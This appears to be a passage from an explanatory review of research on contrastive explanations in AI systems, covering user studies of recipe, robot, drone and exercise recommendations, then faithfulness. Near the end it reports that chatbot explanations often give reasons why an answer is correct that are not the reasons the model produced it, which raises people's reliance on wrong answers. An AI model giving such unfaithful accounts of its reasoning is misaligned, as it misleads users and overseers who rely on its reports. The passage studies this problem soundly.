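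A comparison can also add information that users may not want. In *Evaluation of the User-centric Explanation Strategies for Interactive Recommenders*, a study of food recommendations by Buzcu, Kuru and colleagues, 80 people, mostly students, rated explanations for three recipes. The contrastive explanations compared the recommended recipe with a similar one that the program ranked as less suitable. On average, people rated them lower than explanations based on the recipe's own features or on other users' choices (p = 0.02 in both cases), but the difference was significant for only one of the three recommendation methods. In a later questionnaire, participants also found the contrastive example less clear than the others. One possible reason for these results is that the program chose the second recipe, so many users may not have wondered why it wasn't recommended.

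Contrastive explanations of the software agents that Winikoff studied are shorter than full explanations. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated agents, the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full explanation had more than about ten reasons. The 104 people in Winikoff's survey had mixed preferences when they judged three situations involving a robot that makes pancakes and three involving a search-and-rescue drone. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two of the six situations, the full one in two, and had no clear preference in the other two.

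In one of the situations where people preferred the full explanation, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation used throwing the pancake as the foil, so it left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip, which applied equally to both options. Winikoff suggests that participants did not have that foil in mind. Someone who wondered why the robot had flipped the pancake at all would have needed to know that it was ready.

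The survey also compared separate groups of participants who saw contrastive explanations, full explanations or none. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. But people did not rate the contrastive explanations higher in quality, and neither type of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two situations, people who saw a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw none. Trust may therefore have been higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones partly because the longer, full explanations put people off.

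### What helps people

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested whether contrastive explanations help people learn to make decisions on their own. Participants read descriptions of fictional people and chose the best of seven exercises for each. One of them, Natalie, is 62 and retired, likes indoor group activities, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests pilates for her.

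A one-sided explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, including that it is moderately intense and that people usually do it indoors in a group. The contrastive explanation states that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

The researchers predicted the foil with a simple model of how people without expert knowledge choose exercises, trained on the choices of other online workers. To find the relevant differences, they used a second model, trained on an expert's choices, that scores each exercise with a weighted sum. They subtracted the foil's score from the fact's, term by term, and kept the nonzero terms. This resembles attributing a logit difference, except that it compares two exercises under one scoring formula. GPT-4 then turned the result into a short text.

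The analysis covered 628 people in five groups. Each person answered five questions without help, then 14 with their group's type of support, then five more without help. The table shows the average share of correct answers on the final test, adjusted for scores on the first test, and how often people followed the AI when it was wrong.

| Support | Final test score | Wrong suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
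| None | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice, shown after choosing | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with a predicted foil | 47% | 58% |

People who saw contrasts with a predicted foil scored 8 percentage points higher than those who saw one-sided explanations, or less than half a question on a five-question test. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.35, 95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60) and remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.02). While they still had the AI's help, the two groups chose about equally well (56% and 58% correct).

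It is unclear how much of this gain came from the contrast and how much from the choice of foil. People given a random foil saw the same format but scored on average only 2 points higher than the one-sided group. This suggests that the predicted foil helped because it addressed a mistake people were likely to make. However, its advantage over the random foil was only marginally significant (d = 0.26, p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise usually suited the fictional person in some way, which would have made the two conditions more alike.

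The group that saw a contrast with their own choice did not score significantly differently from the one-sided group or the predicted-foil group, even though their foil was their actual choice rather than a prediction. This suggests that a well-chosen foil is not all that matters. They saw the explanation only after committing to an answer, and they felt less competent and less free to choose than the people who saw a predicted foil. When their choice matched the AI's, they received a one-sided explanation because there was no disagreement to explain.

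Contrastive explanations did not make people better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people with any kind of AI support chose correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. The researchers had designed the mistakes so that the foil was also wrong, and worse than the AI's suggestion, so comparing the two could not lead anyone to the right answer. Buçinca and colleagues also cite a fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, in which showing people evidence both for and against a claim made them rely less on a language model's wrong answers. An explanation that presents the best case for each answer may protect people from the AI's mistakes better than one that supports only the AI's answer.

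How competent participants felt did not correlate with how much they learned, and those who trusted the AI more and felt closer to it tended to follow more of its wrong suggestions. Surveys of which explanations people prefer therefore cannot replace tests of what they learn.

The learning result also has limits. The participants were online workers rather than professionals, and they took the final test immediately, so the study doesn't show how long the gain lasts. With a predicted foil, people who scored high on a measure of open-minded thinking reached 52% on the final test, while the others reached 42%. The researchers excluded people with very low accuracy from the groups that had AI support, but apparently not from the group without it. This may have exaggerated the gains from AI support, though it should matter less for comparisons between types of explanation.

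Winikoff describes a study by Omeiza and colleagues on self-driving cars, in which contrastive explanations did not improve people's understanding but did help them decide who was responsible for a collision or near miss. In Yin and Neubig's study, contrastive explanations made students only slightly better at predicting GPT-2's word choices.

The results suggest that contrast is most useful when there is one obvious alternative, or when people tend to make a particular mistake. A refused applicant has approval in mind and wants to know how to get it. Someone learning to choose exercises benefits from finding out why the popular choice is wrong. Contrast is less useful to someone who only wants to know whether a recipe suits them, and if the program picks the wrong alternative, the explanation can leave out the reason they needed.

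### Reasons that are not the model's own

An explanation can be plausible and useful without being faithful. In the study by Eberle and colleagues, people never marked gendered words as reasons for an occupation, but the models' attributions often ranked such words among the five most important, especially for nurses and surgeons. GPT-2's attributions contained the most gendered words and matched people's highlights least well. If GPT-2 was using gender, an attribution that highlighted "she" would be faithful but implausible, and replacing it with one that matched people's reasons would hide the bias. Jacovi and colleagues' experiments on a similar task suggest that such models do use gender to choose between related professions.

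Explanations written by chatbots have a similar problem. Kim and colleagues stress that these normally give reasons why an answer is correct, which may not be the reasons the model produced it. In their experiment, explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong.

The exercise study did not test faithfulness either, because its explanations compare two recommendations and do not describe the workings of a neural network. The AI was simulated. For 10 of the 14 supported questions, both its suggestion and its reasons came from the expert model. For the other four, the researchers wanted the AI to be wrong, so they took the suggestion from the model of ordinary people's choices but still calculated the reasons from the expert model's weights. Those reasons could teach participants something true about exercise, but they did not explain how the suggestion was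 produced.
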